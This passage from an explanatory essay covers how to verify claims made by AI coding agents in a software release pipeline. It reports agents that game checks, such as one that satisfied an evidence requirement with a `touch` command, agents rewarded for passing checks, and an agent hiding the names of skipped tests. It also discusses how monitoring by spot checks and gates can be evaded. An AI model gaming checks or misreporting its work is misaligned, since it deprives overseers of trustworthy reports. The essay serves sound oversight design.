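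The verifiers rarely helped a framework solve problems it had failed in every unaided run, partly because the verifier had to keep one of the three continuations even if all were wrong. A gate can reject all three. The verifiers also judged reasoning, for which no independent record exists, so these results are not evidence against code that checks signed records. They do suggest that adding a judge after every handoff brings a modest and unpredictable improvement and requires extra model calls.

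### Spot checks

When checking every claim would take too much time or computation, the designer can have the test service recheck a random sample. If each claim has a 10% chance of a recheck, a single false claim has only a 10% chance of being caught, but if the coding agent makes 20 false claims, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The 88% is the chance of discovering that the agent makes false claims. On average, the checks catch two of the twenty false claims and miss eighteen. Spot checks therefore suit claims whose consequences can be repaired later, but the claim that triggers a release needs a check every time.

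The calculation assumes that the agent can't predict which claims the service will recheck. The service should decide whether to recheck each claim after it arrives, using random numbers the agent cannot see. The calculation also assumes that a recheck always exposes a false claim. If a flaky test lets one false claim in ten survive the rerun, the chance of catching at least one of twenty falls to about 85%. The pipeline also has to keep the commit and the container image, or nobody can repeat the run.

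The service can also use a sample to estimate how reliable the sender is. Suppose it rechecks 100 of 1,000 claims and finds two false ones. The best estimate of the false-claim rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%. If the service finds no false claims, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. The release team can use these estimates instead of the assumed 2% in the cost calculation above.

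When a spot check exposes a false claim, the service can recheck all the agent's recent claims and require evidence for every new one until the rate of false claims falls. The threat of a check may not deter the agent. A model that keeps no memory between sessions cannot learn from a failed check in an earlier one, so the people who configure or train it have to correct the problem.

### When agents work towards the check

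An evidence requirement describes something easier to observe than what the designer wants. For example, a designer who wants payments to work may require a passing test suite. An agent that retries until it passes the check, or that was rewarded in training for passing such checks, will find ways to pass that the designer did not foresee, as the agent that ran `touch` did with one command.

A requirement can also fail when every agent meets it honestly. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes Zabriskie, an app where friends discuss concerts as they happen. Its coding agents had to attach a permit to every pull request, and each permit needed a proof file that pointed to passing tests. The agents complied and the tests passed, but no test checked that a page would load, and during a live show every page of the app was blank.

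Reverting the change through a pull request would have meant waiting about ten minutes for a permit and a full set of checks, so Meiklejohn bypassed the gate and rolled back three deployments directly with the hosting company. A designer can plan for this by setting a separate requirement for rollbacks. A person's approval could be enough to restore a package if its hash matches a version that has already passed the gate.

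Examining the product in use can narrow the gap between the check and the purpose. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, Meiklejohn argues that a check is stronger when it uses a different form of the work from the one the agent produced. Running code is a better check than rereading it, and for a visual change, a screenshot of the finished page is better still. He cites the coding tool Cursor, whose agent takes a screenshot of its work and corrects what looks wrong. The argument is plausible, and a screenshot would have exposed Zabriskie's blank pages, but he offers no measurements that isolate the effect. For the payments library, the equivalent would be a trial purchase and refund on a test account.

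Hidden tests make it harder to write code that satisfies only the check. In *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested*, agents had to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program, and 222 hidden tests compared their code with the original. When agents received feedback, they saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. From a name such as "refund_after_expiry", an agent can work out what to fix but not the exact values to return. The researchers also audited the agents' code for properties that the test score did not measure. The release team could likewise keep some checks out of the gate and use them only to see whether code that passes the gate is still good.

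The gate also needs a limit on resubmissions, because each one gives faulty code another chance to pass. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Case allows at most two rounds of revision by default after a failed check, and the pipeline stops earlier if two rounds in a row fail in the same way.

Designers also have to revise the requirements as they learn how agents meet them. In Case, a separate agent reads the record of each run and proposes changes, which Nisi reviews by hand. This agent found that the verifier kept failing to check whether an example app used the new code at all. After Nisi added that check, the next run caught a change that would otherwise have shipped broken. The human review matters because an agent that could edit the requirements directly could also remove the ones that block it.

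### Requirements between organisations

Inside one company, the release team can simply install the gate. If the coding agent belongs to a supplier, the release team still controls what its own gate accepts, but it can't make the supplier run a test service or keep records. A contract can, by specifying

- who operates the test service and which keys it signs with;
- how quickly the supplier must report a stolen key;
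- how long it keeps the code and test environments that spot checks need;
- who pays when a signed claim turns out to be false.

The supplier's agent may also have good reasons to withhold evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that hold private information and act for different principals, the people or companies they serve. It compares these failures with MAST and finds that some acts serve one principal faithfully but are failures for the other. A coding agent that hides the names of skipped tests may be protecting its own company's secrets while misleading the release agent. The contract can specify in advance which records the supplier must disclose, or have the test service sign a summary that omits the names.

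Standards bodies such as the IETF and the FIDO Alliance define common formats, but a company has to use them only if a contract or law requires it. Card networks, for example, use contracts to require businesses that handle card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, whose rules include testing and approving changes to live systems and keeping audit logs for at least a year. These rules apply whether a person or an agent wrote the change. The networks could in principle also use their contracts to require signed evidence for agents' actions.

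Regulators can impose duties on companies that have no contract with each other. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. A pipeline that releases a software library would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

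The Act's logging rules also require less than the release agent needs. They require a log, but they do not require that a party independent of the operator write it or that one agent attach evidence to its messages to another. A company that wants independent records of its supplier's test runs has to negotiate for them.
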